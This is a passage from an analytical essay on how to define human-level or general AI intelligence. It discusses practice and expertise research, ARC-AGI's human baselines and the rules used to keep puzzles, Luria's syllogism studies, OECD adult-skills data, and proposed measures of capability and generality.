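Byrnes's examples vary widely in difficulty. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he imagines asking a general system how a protein folds. If it doesn't know, it downloads AlphaFold, and if AlphaFold doesn't exist, it reads the textbooks and tries to invent it. Very few people could invent AlphaFold, whereas almost anyone can learn to drive. Byrnes does say there that he is comparing the system with a "very competent" human. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier version of his account from 2024, describes an AI that founds a company and runs it as well as the best chief executive who works remotely.

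Critics reply that nearly everyone can figure things out to some extent, but hardly anyone can do it well enough to build a company with a billion dollars in yearly revenue. Byrnes has answered that he meant the company as an example of something AI obviously couldn't do yet, not as part of the definition. That is fair, but it leaves open how good a machine has to be at figuring things out. Like Hassabis, he points to the human brain as proof that such machines are possible, but both a learner driver and the whole society that took thousands of years to get from the first words to microchips have the same brain design.

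### A month's training for the median person

In the 2025 online discussion that produced the labels "baby AGI" and "weak AGI", one participant suggested a more exact standard, that an AGI should be able to do every task on a computer as well as the median person could after a month's training. He pointed out that most people don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play at a rating of about 1,000. Another participant added that the machine might need the same training as the person, since it couldn't know an organisation's confidential procedures, for instance, until somebody showed it.

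This standard is fairer to the herder than a test of what he already knows. But a month of full-time training is only about 160 hours, which is enough to learn the basics of a spreadsheet but far too little for most professions. After a month of studying X-rays, the median person would still be a poor radiologist, so a machine could meet the standard and be just as poor at radiology. Allowing ten years of training instead would make the standard much more demanding.

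The standard also compares the machine with a composite human again, since a month's training in each of a thousand tasks would take one person 83 years. A better test would choose a task at random once the machine was finished, and give the machine and a sample of people the same month to learn it. People would then need only the ability to learn whichever task was chosen, rather than training in all of them.

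### When the two bars meet

Let p(t, T) be the share of people who could do task t after T hours of teaching. With no teaching, this is the p(t) of the original definitions. The tasks that nearly everyone could do after T hours are then

L(T) = {t : p(t, T) ≥ 1 − ε}.

L(0) is the shared-ability bar, and more teaching can only add tasks to it, provided people don't forget what they have learned.

If p(t, T) rises towards 1 for specialist tasks as T grows, L(T) eventually includes nearly every task on the best-human bar, and the two bars become nearly the same. The argument that Einstein's physics is a human ability would then be right in a strong sense, because almost anyone could have learned it. If p(t, T) levels off at, say, 0.05, most people could never do the task however long they studied, and the two bars remain different.

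Even if most people could learn what specialists do, nobody could learn all the specialist skills. A working life of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, enough for eight skills that take 10,000 hours each. At most, nearly everyone could learn any one specialist skill, or a handful of them. A machine would match this capacity if it could learn any of them on request, even if it didn't have them all from the start.

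Reading and written arithmetic show how far p(t, T) can rise. A thousand years ago the median person could do neither, and an observer might well have thought that only a clever minority could learn them. Nearly everyone can now do both in countries where all children go to school. But reading became universal partly because teachers could break it into small steps, and not every specialist skill would necessarily spread the same way.

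### The student who remembered 79 digits

Few experiments have tried to take an ordinary person to an extraordinary level. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) did so in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* with S.F., an undergraduate whose memory and intelligence were average for a student. They read him random digits at one per second and asked him to repeat them in order. They made the next list one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. He practised for about an hour a day, three to five days a week, for more than a year and a half.

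S.F. could at first recall about seven digits in a row, like most people. After more than 230 hours of practice he could recall 79, and on other tests with digits he did as well as memory experts who had trained all their lives. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became three minutes and 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. When the experimenters switched him from digits to letters after three months, he could recall only about six. He had learned a method for remembering digits, but his memory in general had not improved.

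Ericsson, Chase and Faloon concluded that there was seemingly no limit to how far practice could improve memory. Their result shows that p(t, T) is above zero for people without a special gift, but it is much weaker evidence of how high the curve goes. S.F. was a volunteer who happened to know a great many running times and was willing to keep going for months. If the experimenters had picked him at random, his success would suggest that at least 1 person in 20 could do the same, because otherwise the chance of finding one at the first attempt would have been below 5 per cent. They taught S.F.'s method to a second runner, who eventually passed 100 digits. In his later book *Peak*, written with Robert Pool, Ericsson describes another trainee who got stuck at around 20 digits after about 50 hours and gave up.

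### Practice and talent

Studies of skilled people cover far more cases, although they observe practice instead of assigning it. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 such studies, which compared how much 11,135 people had practised with how well they performed. The table gives the share of the variance in performance that was associated with differences in practice. The last column is an estimate of how widely performance would still vary among people who had all practised the same amount, calculated as the square root of one minus that share.

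| Field | Variance that practice accounts for | Spread left among people with equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 86% |
| Music | 21% | 89% |
| Sports | 18% | 91% |
| Education | 4% | 98% |
| Professions | under 1% | over 99% |

A correction in 2018 changed these shares by only a couple of percentage points.

Ericsson, whose work had made deliberate practice famous, objected that many of the studies had not measured it. He defined it as exercises that a teacher designs for one student, with immediate feedback, and not just hours spent on an activity. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice on the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, kept only the studies that came closer to this definition. Practice then accounted for 29 per cent of the variance, or 61 per cent after they corrected for measurement error. This error is likely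 to be large, because most people have to estimate from memory how much they practised as children.

Even with the figure of 61 per cent, performance among people with equal practice would vary 62 per cent as widely as it does in the whole sample. The remaining variation reflects talent, but also the quality of teaching, the age at which people started, their health and luck.

Both percentages describe how people differ given the lives they have actually led, not the share of people who could learn a skill. If every violinist in a sample had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would account for none of the differences between them, even though none of them could have played without it. And in a sample where everyone could eventually reach professional level, some quickly and some slowly, practice might account for only a modest share of the differences. To find p(t, T), one would need to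 know what would happen if many more people had received a great deal of teaching.

Chess provides better evidence on this question because ratings measure skill precisely. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) surveyed 104 Argentine players about their training. Those who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours on average, but the quickest had needed about 3,000 and the slowest about 23,600, nearly eight times as long. Some other players had trained for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

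By Chollet's measure, the quickest player looks far more efficient than the slowest, though some of that may reflect better coaching or an earlier start. The failures after 25,000 hours suggest that p(t, T) for master-level chess levels off below 1. But all of these people had chosen to play a lot of chess. Suppose that 1,000 children take up the game, 900 stop within a year and ten of the rest become masters. The time those ten took doesn't show how the 900 would have done. If the 900 stopped because they found chess hard, p(t, T) for the whole population is lower than the club players' record suggests, but it could be just as high if they stopped because they preferred football.

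Practice can take at least some ordinary people much further than their early performance suggests. But people differ severalfold in how much practice they need, and some who try very hard don't reach the top levels. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of people who could become chess masters, let alone research mathematicians.

### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and either man, because all human brains have nearly the same design. If he is right, a machine that reached the shared-ability bar would soon reach the best-human bar.

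AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gathers evidence that human intelligence varies widely. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. Under the rating formula, a player rated 2,000 points lower than their opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games.

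Machines have also taken a long time to cross the range of human ability in some games. Chess programs needed roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800, and draughts programs took about as long to get from good amateur to world class. AI Impacts notes that most of its examples are board games, so the timing may differ for other abilities. The examples also predate the present generation of AI. Recent models have quickly mastered tests meant to last for years, which suggests that machines now cross the range faster.

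How wide the range of human ability looks depends heavily on the scale. Wechsler's *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) compared roughly the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with a natural scale, such as running speed, and found that the best usually did only two or three times as well. On measures of learning, the gap can be larger. In a 1960s experiment on learning to pick the odd one out of a set of objects, monkeys took 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. In ratio terms, the children were closer to the monkeys than to the best humans. But this was a single small study, and most of those children would have learned faster a few years later.

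None of these comparisons separates ability from training. A chess beginner and a world champion differ by tens of thousands of hours of practice as well as in innate ability, and Putnam scores reflect years of studying mathematics. People could also differ widely in ability despite having similar brains. AI Impacts points out that runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the worst runners are far slower than the best. Small harmful mutations could produce such differences, much as breaking a random part can make a machine a lot worse. A wide range of present skills is therefore compatible with both the curve that rises towards 1 and the one that levels off.

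### Discoveries that nobody can teach

All this evidence concerns skills that somebody already knows how to teach. The best-human bar also includes discoveries, for which p(t, T) is hard to define. Thousands of students learn general relativity every year, so the share of people who could understand it after enough teaching may be quite high. But a student who has been taught the theory can no longer discover it. To test whether a student could discover it, a teacher could teach only the physics and mathematics that came before, and the student would have to work out the final step alone.

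We can't tell from history how long other physicists would have needed to find general relativity. Einstein had colleagues with as much training as he had who didn't find it, but they had only a few years before he published. If he had died in 1910, someone else might have found it by 1925, or not until 1960.

An experiment could not easily settle the question either. Suppose researchers gave 300 people the best scientific education available and none of them made a major discovery. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, or it could be 1 in a million. The trial would hardly distinguish between these rates, although they imply very different things about what the rest of us can do.

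Discoveries are also weak evidence of how much people differ in ability, because we choose them as examples for being at the very top of the human range. Someone had to be the first to find relativity, so most people would not have found it before Einstein whether human abilities were nearly equal or enormously different. For rare achievements, then, we are guessing whether we say that anyone could have done it or that only a genius could.

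### Whether people are general at all

Even if everyone could learn everything that anyone has learned, Goldfeder and colleagues would deny that this made human intelligence general. They distinguish two reasons for calling it general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, from moving about to abstract thought. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They reject both as circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then concludes that humans have it.

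Their main example against the second reason is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player of all time. They argue that we call him good only because we compare him with other people. He isn't good compared with the best computers, and it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. Carlsen shows how far human adaptation can go in chess, which in their view isn't very far.

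The example shows that people can be poor at something they have worked on for decades, but not that they can learn only a few kinds of thing, which is what a lack of generality would normally mean. Someone who can get by in twenty languages has a general ability with languages, even if native speakers do better in each of them. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better case with things that people can't do well at all, such as finding their way by echolocation.

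Hassabis and Elon Musk replied in 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean doing well in every possible environment. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two argued that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. They said the brain could likewise learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

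Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention. They argue that people can therefore handle only a tiny part of all possible problems, and feel general because they can't see the problems they can't handle. This objection to Hassabis and Musk's reply seems right. A person with a pencil could in principle follow the instructions of a chess program, but if the program examined a million positions a second and the person took a minute over each, one second of the program's work would take the person almost two years without sleep. With unlimited time and memory, an old home computer would also be a universal machine, and nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent.

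But the answer also applies to every machine. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for assigning yes or no to every combination of ten switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No physical system could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules. If being general required more than that, nothing could be general. We normally use the word less strictly, as when we call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat every disease.

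Chollet accepts much of the criticism but still compares machines with people. He notes that people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route, and are almost helpless with shapes in four dimensions. He concludes that generality is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range we can sensibly test at present. Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction, but it hardly is one, since an ability can be general for a certain range of tasks just as a person can be tall for a certain group.

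Their proposed alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence," also depends on learning. Such a system would learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, and would acquire useful skills that people lack. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. For important tasks that people can do, this bar is higher than the best-human bar, and someone would have to decide which tasks are important.

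Yampolskiy (2020) made a stricter form of this denial earlier, in *Human ≠ AGI*. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this definition because machines can already do things that no unaided person seems able to learn, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing, or predicting from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. To show that people can't learn a task, he suggests estimating how long an average person would need to learn it and checking whether 120 years would be enough. In the notation above, p(t, T) for such a task is 0 for every T within a lifetime.

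He also repeats a thought experiment of Yann LeCun's, in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a fixed, scrambled order. The signals contain as much information as before, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The simplest kind of neural network, which makes no assumption about which points in a picture are neighbours, would learn from scrambled pictures as easily as from normal ones. But it learns from normal ones much more slowly than networks that do make that assumption. Chollet concludes that, in general, what people are born with limits what they can learn and is also the reason they learn so well.

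Yampolskiy concludes that "human-level" and "general" are different standards, and that a truly general machine would already be a superintelligence. This sets the bar for AGI far above even the most capable humans, but it doesn't make "human-level" any clearer. He imagines a company whose human-level AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and whose engineers explain that most people can't either. The customer is surprised, presumably because she expected a human-level machine to do more than most humans can. Yampolskiy also says that only a tiny share of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics, but he doesn't say whether a human-level machine would have to.

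## Whether nearly everyone passes the tests called easy for humans

Anyone who wants to judge machines by the shared-ability bar has to say which tasks nearly everyone can do. Multiplying 317 by 913 in your head is not one of them. Tests whose makers describe them as easy for people are the obvious candidates, but "easy for people" might mean that nearly everyone passes, or only that some ordinary people do.

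### Coloured grids and games without instructions

The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape.

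*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains that its puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. Every puzzle is meant to be new, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The makers want puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines because, as the diagnosis argument suggests, failures on such puzzles show most clearly what a machine lacks.

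ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click the mouse, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve "100% of the environments". The table shows how the makers and one outside group tested people on the three versions.

| Test | People tested | People per task | Average individual result | Rule for keeping a task |
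|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private puzzles | 2 | 2 | 97% and 98% | none reported |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 1,729 | about 10 | 76% (training set), 64% (evaluation set) | none, since the puzzles were already public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 | 2 to 10 | 62% of all test grids tried | at least two people solved it |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 | 10 | no average reported | at least two people finished every level |

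Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and between them solved every one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). They may not have been typical. Chollet and colleagues say that people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution" could solve over 97 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, and these two scored about that.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the public puzzles to a much larger group recruited online, allowing three attempts at each puzzle. The average person failed about a quarter of the training puzzles and more than a third of the evaluation puzzles. Yet 98.8 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one person, and over 90 per cent were solved by at least three.

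Most of the ARC-AGI-2 sessions with people took place in San Diego. Participants earned 115 to 150 dollars for 90 minutes, plus five dollars for each puzzle solved. In the figures reported after the final puzzles were chosen, people solved 66 per cent of the test grids they tried, or 75 per cent of attempts when counted by puzzle. The 100 per cent in descriptions of the test means only that at least two people solved each puzzle.

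The makers also moved the puzzles that most people solved easily into a public training set, which doesn't count towards a machine's score. Those puzzles would have suited the shared-ability bar best. The makers wanted ARC-AGI-2 to measure a wider range of human reasoning than ARC-AGI-1, which the most able people found too easy. That was a good reason, but a test that separates able people from less able ones can't consist of tasks that nearly everyone can do.

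### What the two-person rule lets in

Suppose that a share p of people can solve a puzzle, that n people chosen at random try it, and that everyone who can solve it does. The makers keep the puzzle if at least two succeed, so the chance that they keep it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The first subtraction is the chance that nobody solves it, and the second the chance that exactly one person does.

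| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | Chance of keeping it with 2 testers | With 9 testers | With 100 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 36% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 4% | 56% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | under 1% | 7% | 96% |
| 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 26% |

With nine testers, the rule keeps more than half of the puzzles that only 20 per cent of people can solve. If half the candidates were puzzles of this kind and half were puzzles that 60 per cent of people can solve, about 36 per cent of the surviving puzzles would be the harder kind. Adding testers makes the rule more lenient, until it eventually keeps every puzzle that some people can solve, as the best-human bar does.

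A panel's score of 100 per cent is therefore the score of a composite human, who gives the best answer anyone on the panel gave to each puzzle. That composite is still far less able than Einstein, because a puzzle that only 1 person in 100 can solve will seldom qualify when the panel is nine people from the general public. The average results also suggest that most of the puzzles are easier than the hardest the rule would allow.

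LeGris and colleagues take their panel result to mean that human intelligence is "in principle capable" of solving any ARC puzzle, which is a claim about the kind of brain people share. They also compare their best-performance score, as a goal for machines, to expertise at chess and Go. Both are reasonable uses of the data, but neither shows that nearly everyone can solve the puzzles.

A rule suited to the shared-ability bar would have to count failures. Even ten successes out of ten would be weak evidence that nearly everyone can solve a puzzle, because a puzzle that only 80 per cent of people can solve would produce that result 11 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of people can solve a puzzle, the makers would need 59 people in a row to succeed, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

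Leaving out the failures also affects how ARC-AGI-3 scores machines. It compares the number of actions a machine takes on a level with a human baseline calculated only from people who finished that level. If four of the ten testers finish, the baseline is the third-best result, which is better than seven of the ten achieved. If all ten finish, the baseline is the sixth-best result, which is about average. The baseline is therefore furthest above an ordinary person's performance on the levels that people find hardest. ARC-AGI-3 then squares the ratio of the baseline to the number of actions taken, so anyone who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the marks.

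### Failing a puzzle one could have solved

All these scores measure what people did during the test. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a comparison of people and AI models on similar puzzles, criticises treating accuracy as a measure of underlying ability. A person who could have solved a puzzle may misread it, get bored or click on the wrong square.

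Many of the people who failed ARC-AGI-3 games apparently gave up. Participants had about 20 minutes for each game before staff prompted them to stop, but the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, less than the 8.1 minutes of the median success. Some people raced through the games, abandoning hard ones to collect the five-dollar bonus on easy ones. The makers excluded those sessions because they judged that these people had misunderstood the incentive.

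Giving up early doesn't prove that someone could have gone on to succeed, though. As a rough calculation, let p be the share of people who could solve a puzzle, and m the share of those people who do solve it on the day. If nobody solves a puzzle by luck, the observed success rate is p × m. If 95 per cent of people could solve the average ARC-AGI-2 test grid and 66 per cent did, m would be about 0.69, so nearly a third of the capable people must have failed for some reason other than inability. That seems too many for volunteers who were earning money for each success, although p is probably somewhat higher than 66 per cent.

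Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's success on ARC-AGI-2 and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. This supports the makers' claim that the puzzles test a common ability. But everyone in the sample had chosen to spend 90 minutes solving puzzles on a computer, and some adults would find even that difficult.

### Reading and arithmetic

Reading a simple text and doing basic sums seem like safer choices for tests that nearly everyone can pass. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests adults on both directly. Its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries, according to Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. The survey covered literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal when the method isn't obvious and the situation may change.

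On average across OECD countries, 18 per cent of adults lacked basic proficiency in all three areas tested, according to the OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*. The OECD's summary of the results, *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), gives a range from 7 per cent in Japan to 44 per cent in Chile and describes these adults as struggling to read simple texts or solve basic arithmetic. Human Resources Online reports that 26 per cent of adults scored at the survey's Level 1 or below in literacy.

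If "nearly everyone" means at least 95 per cent of people, these skills do not meet the shared-ability bar in any country surveyed, even Japan. Adults in the lowest bands can still answer some of the questions, because the levels are bands on a continuous scale. But a test-maker who wants tasks with p(t) near 1 would have to choose very short, simple texts.

This is hardly evidence that a fifth of adults couldn't learn to read well. The OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* says that people acquire literacy and numeracy largely through formal education, and the gap between Japan and Chile surely has more to do with schools and circumstances than with innate ability. Low literacy still complicates testing, because some people can't read well enough to take a written test such as GAIA, whatever their other abilities. ARC-AGI avoids this problem by using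 grids without words.

### White bears and camels

The best-known evidence that reasoning, like reading, isn't universal comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who went to Central Asia in 1931 to study how people's thinking changed as their society modernised. *What Is Going Through Your Mind?* describes how he compared illiterate peasants, barely literate workers on collective farms and young people with a few years of schooling. He gave them syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion follows from the statements before it. For example, he told them that cotton grows where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow in England.

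Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked him what colour the bears there were. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. He would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear, but he wouldn't accept a conclusion based only on words.

Later studies in other countries found much the same pattern. *Situated learning and logic* (Kurvers, 2017), a set of lecture slides, lists six studies side by side. Adults who couldn't read answered from the premises only 14 to 30 per cent of the time. In Luria's study, they did so 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for literate people. One of the six studies, by Scribner and Cole, separated the effect of reading from that of schooling. People who could read the Vai script, which Liberians learn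 outside school, scored 29 per cent, hardly better than people who couldn't read, who scored 27 per cent. Those who had been to school scored 50 per cent, so schooling seems to matter more than being able to read.

The blogger Scott Alexander used Luria's interviews in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, his 2022 reply to Gary Marcus. As Alexander understood him, Marcus thought that language models' ridiculous mistakes, which no human would make, proved they had no model of the world. Alexander answered that people make such mistakes too. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right against 63 per cent for the model GPT-3. He concluded from the interviews that the mind starts with abilities too weak to solve simple logical problems, and that people become good at logic if they grow up in a culture with a strong tradition of abstract thought and are old enough,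 clever enough and paying attention.

Alexander quoted the psychologist James Flynn's paraphrase of the interviews, which leaves out some of the best reasoning. A comment under *One question, two answers, three interpretations*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a fuller version of one interview from the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Luria told a villager, Nazir-Said, that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B. is in Germany, then asked whether B. had camels. Nazir-Said repeated the problem exactly, then said that there probably were camels if the city was large, because a large city would have Kazakhs or Kirghiz in it.

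Shalizi points out that this is a good argument if Kazakhs and Kirghiz always keep camels. Nazir-Said was reasoning from what he knew about cities and ignoring what a stranger had told him about Germany. Shalizi also suggests that the collective-farm workers may have done better only because they were more willing to cooperate with the Russians. Another commenter thinks the villagers took the problems for trick questions from the authorities and stuck to what they had seen themselves, as if in court. But Luria's team held long conversations in the relaxed setting of a tea house and presented the problems as something like riddles, which the villagers knew well.

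A later experiment strongly suggests that the villagers could reason from unfamiliar premises but relied on their own experience instead. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, researchers gave such problems to adults with no schooling and adults with limited schooling. With minimal instructions, both groups relied on their own experience, as Luria's villagers had. When the researchers asked them to imagine that the premises described a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from the premises.

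One extra instruction can't teach anyone logic, so these adults could already reason from premises and had thought the question was about the real world. This counts against Alexander's claim that people need an abstract tradition before they can reason this way, but it doesn't undermine his reply to Marcus. A ridiculous answer is not enough to show that a villager or a program lacks an ability.

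For the shared-ability bar, this means that p(t) depends on how the examiner asks the question. "Draw a conclusion from two statements" may belong on the list even if "answer this syllogism" doesn't. The same could be true of ARC puzzles. Luria's illiterate villagers called a drawn circle a plate or a moon, and a square a door or a mirror. When he tried to teach them to sort objects into abstract categories, they soon went back to grouping them by use and considered the abstract categories unimportant. Someone who sees a square as a door can still notice that it has moved two places to the left, but may not look if the exercise seems pointless.

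### What nearly everyone can do

Some adults fail tests of whether they understand that other people can be mistaken, even though anyone who corrects a lost traveller or plans a surprise relies on that understanding. Psychologists test it by asking what a person with a false belief will think or do. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, eight hearing, Spanish-speaking adults who had never gone to school took two such tests. Four passed one and three passed the other. *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task* found that reading ability accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in scores among illiterate and literate adults.

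Eight people are too few to give a reliable rate. If half of unschooled adults couldn't grasp that other people can be wrong, they would find it hard to bargain, gossip or bring up children. A more likely explanation is that the tests also measure familiarity with being tested, as Luria's did.

The abilities most likely to be nearly universal are the ones people use without an examiner. Luria's interviews are good evidence that conversation is one. The man who wouldn't discuss white bears had followed the question, given his reasons and said what sort of witness would change his mind. Finding one's way around a familiar place is probably another, as is learning a household routine, such as where a family keeps things and what has to happen before dinner. The evidence for these two comes mostly from daily life, since adults who can't do them usually need someone to look after them and most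 adults don't.

Some people lack even these abilities, including people with severe dementia and deaf adults who have no established language to converse in because they grew up without access to any sign language.

These abilities are all hard to test in writing. A written test requires reading, and it usually removes part of the task. Someone in an unfamiliar kitchen has to notice that the matches are on the high shelf and that nobody touches the blue cup, but a written description has already picked out the details that matter. Written directions name the landmarks, and a map tests map-reading, which many people learn at school. Much of the skill in conversation is noticing that the other person has misunderstood and trying again, which a fixed list of questions can't test.

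Test-makers also tend to give everyone the same question, but people use these abilities in different places. The herder can find his way across his pasture and the accountant can find hers around Lisbon, but each would get lost in the other's surroundings. Hardly any route has a p(t) near 1. Nearly everyone can learn their way around a place after spending some time there, so a fair test has to include the learning.

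Such a test is possible. Examiners could show someone around an unfamiliar house one morning, explaining the routine aloud, then move the kettle and ask the person to make breakfast there the next day. A machine could take the same test through a camera, telling a human assistant what to do. For each household routine, the examiners would need to test dozens of people, including some who had never been to school, and find out whether anyone who failed had misunderstood the request. That would take far longer than marking coloured grids, and two examiners might disagree about whether someone had passed.

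## Whether success on specialist tests shows general intelligence

Chen and colleagues count olympiad medals as evidence that machines have general intelligence, but we can infer much less from a medal about a machine than about a person. When a person wins a gold medal in mathematics, we assume she can also do ordinary things, such as make breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen, and we are nearly always right.

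### What we infer from a medal

One reason to think that success on specialist tests shows general intelligence is that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed early in the twentieth century.

Suppose scores on two tests are jointly normal with correlation r. People who score x standard deviations above the mean on the first test will score an average of rx standard deviations above the mean on the second, and their scores will vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Our mathematician might be 3 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics, a level that about 1 person in 740 reaches. If r were 0, her chance of being in the bottom 5 per cent on the second test would be 1 in 20, like anyone else's. With a correlation of 0.3 it is about 1 in 260, and with 0.5 about 1 in 7,000.

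We hardly need the correlation to predict that a specialist can do ordinary tasks. If 98 per cent of adults can make breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen, a mathematician probably can too, even if being good at mathematics makes no difference.

Neither reason applies to a machine. Calculators and chess programs are superhuman at one thing and useless at almost everything else, so we can't assume that a machine has the ordinary abilities. Correlations among machines' abilities are also hard to interpret, because machines don't form a natural population. Anyone could add a million copies of a chess program to the sample, which would change the correlations without changing what any machine can do. Similarly, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that, at best, skill at IQ-test puzzles correlates with a wider ability in one species,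 humans.

### Measuring capability and generality separately

A measure that works for machines would have to apply to a single system, without comparing it to a population. Researchers proposed one in 2021. They sort tasks by difficulty and find the share ψ(h) that the system solves at each difficulty h. Its capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

They then calculate the spread, which is larger when the system fails easy tasks and solves hard ones:

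S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. The researchers also rescale it to run from −1 to 1. A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of 0 and the highest possible generality.

The table compares four imaginary systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. Half of the tasks at each difficulty are mathematical.

| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality (−1 to 1) |
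|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | all the mathematics and nothing else | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | only tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |
| D | everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the test had the same number of tasks at each difficulty, A, B and C would all score 50 per cent, but only A's score would be a good indication of which tasks it could do. D is fully general but not very capable, much like a machine that barely meets the shared-ability bar.

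The researchers applied these measures to people, animals and machines. When 496 people tried 23 mazes, their rescaled generality averaged 0.31, and about 13 per cent scored below zero because they did worse on the easier mazes. On puzzles about series of letters, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were very capable at these puzzles but less general than most people, because they solved some hard series that followed such patterns and failed easy ones that didn't.

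People were also the most general group at recognising distorted pictures, ahead of macaques and six neural networks. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from as many as 71 earlier ones. Most showed little generality, since they did only slightly better with a few smells to remember than with many. Machines beat people on one set of simple learning tasks, but people were more general overall. More capable individuals were usually at least as general as others. All the machines predate current language models, so we can't infer from these results how general the newest systems are.

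The results also depend on how difficulty is measured. For the letter series, the researchers measured it by the length and running time of the program needed to produce the answer. Where no such measure exists, a task can be called hard if few people solve it. But then a machine that tends to fail at different tasks than people do will look less general than it is, because the scale reflects human strengths and weaknesses.

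### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect different things to be hard for AI systems than for people. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as we do, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. The terms describe how much an intelligence resembles ours, not how great it is. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI stranger than either. A strange intelligence will often have a jagged profile.

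Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are many of both and no single correct way to weight them, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that one can rank all intelligent beings on a single scale. Suppose one machine scores 10 for mathematics and 4 for household tasks, and another scores 6 and 7. If both subjects count equally, the first machine ranks higher, with an average of 7 to the second's 6.5. If mathematics counts for a quarter, the second ranks higher, with 6.75 to 5.5.

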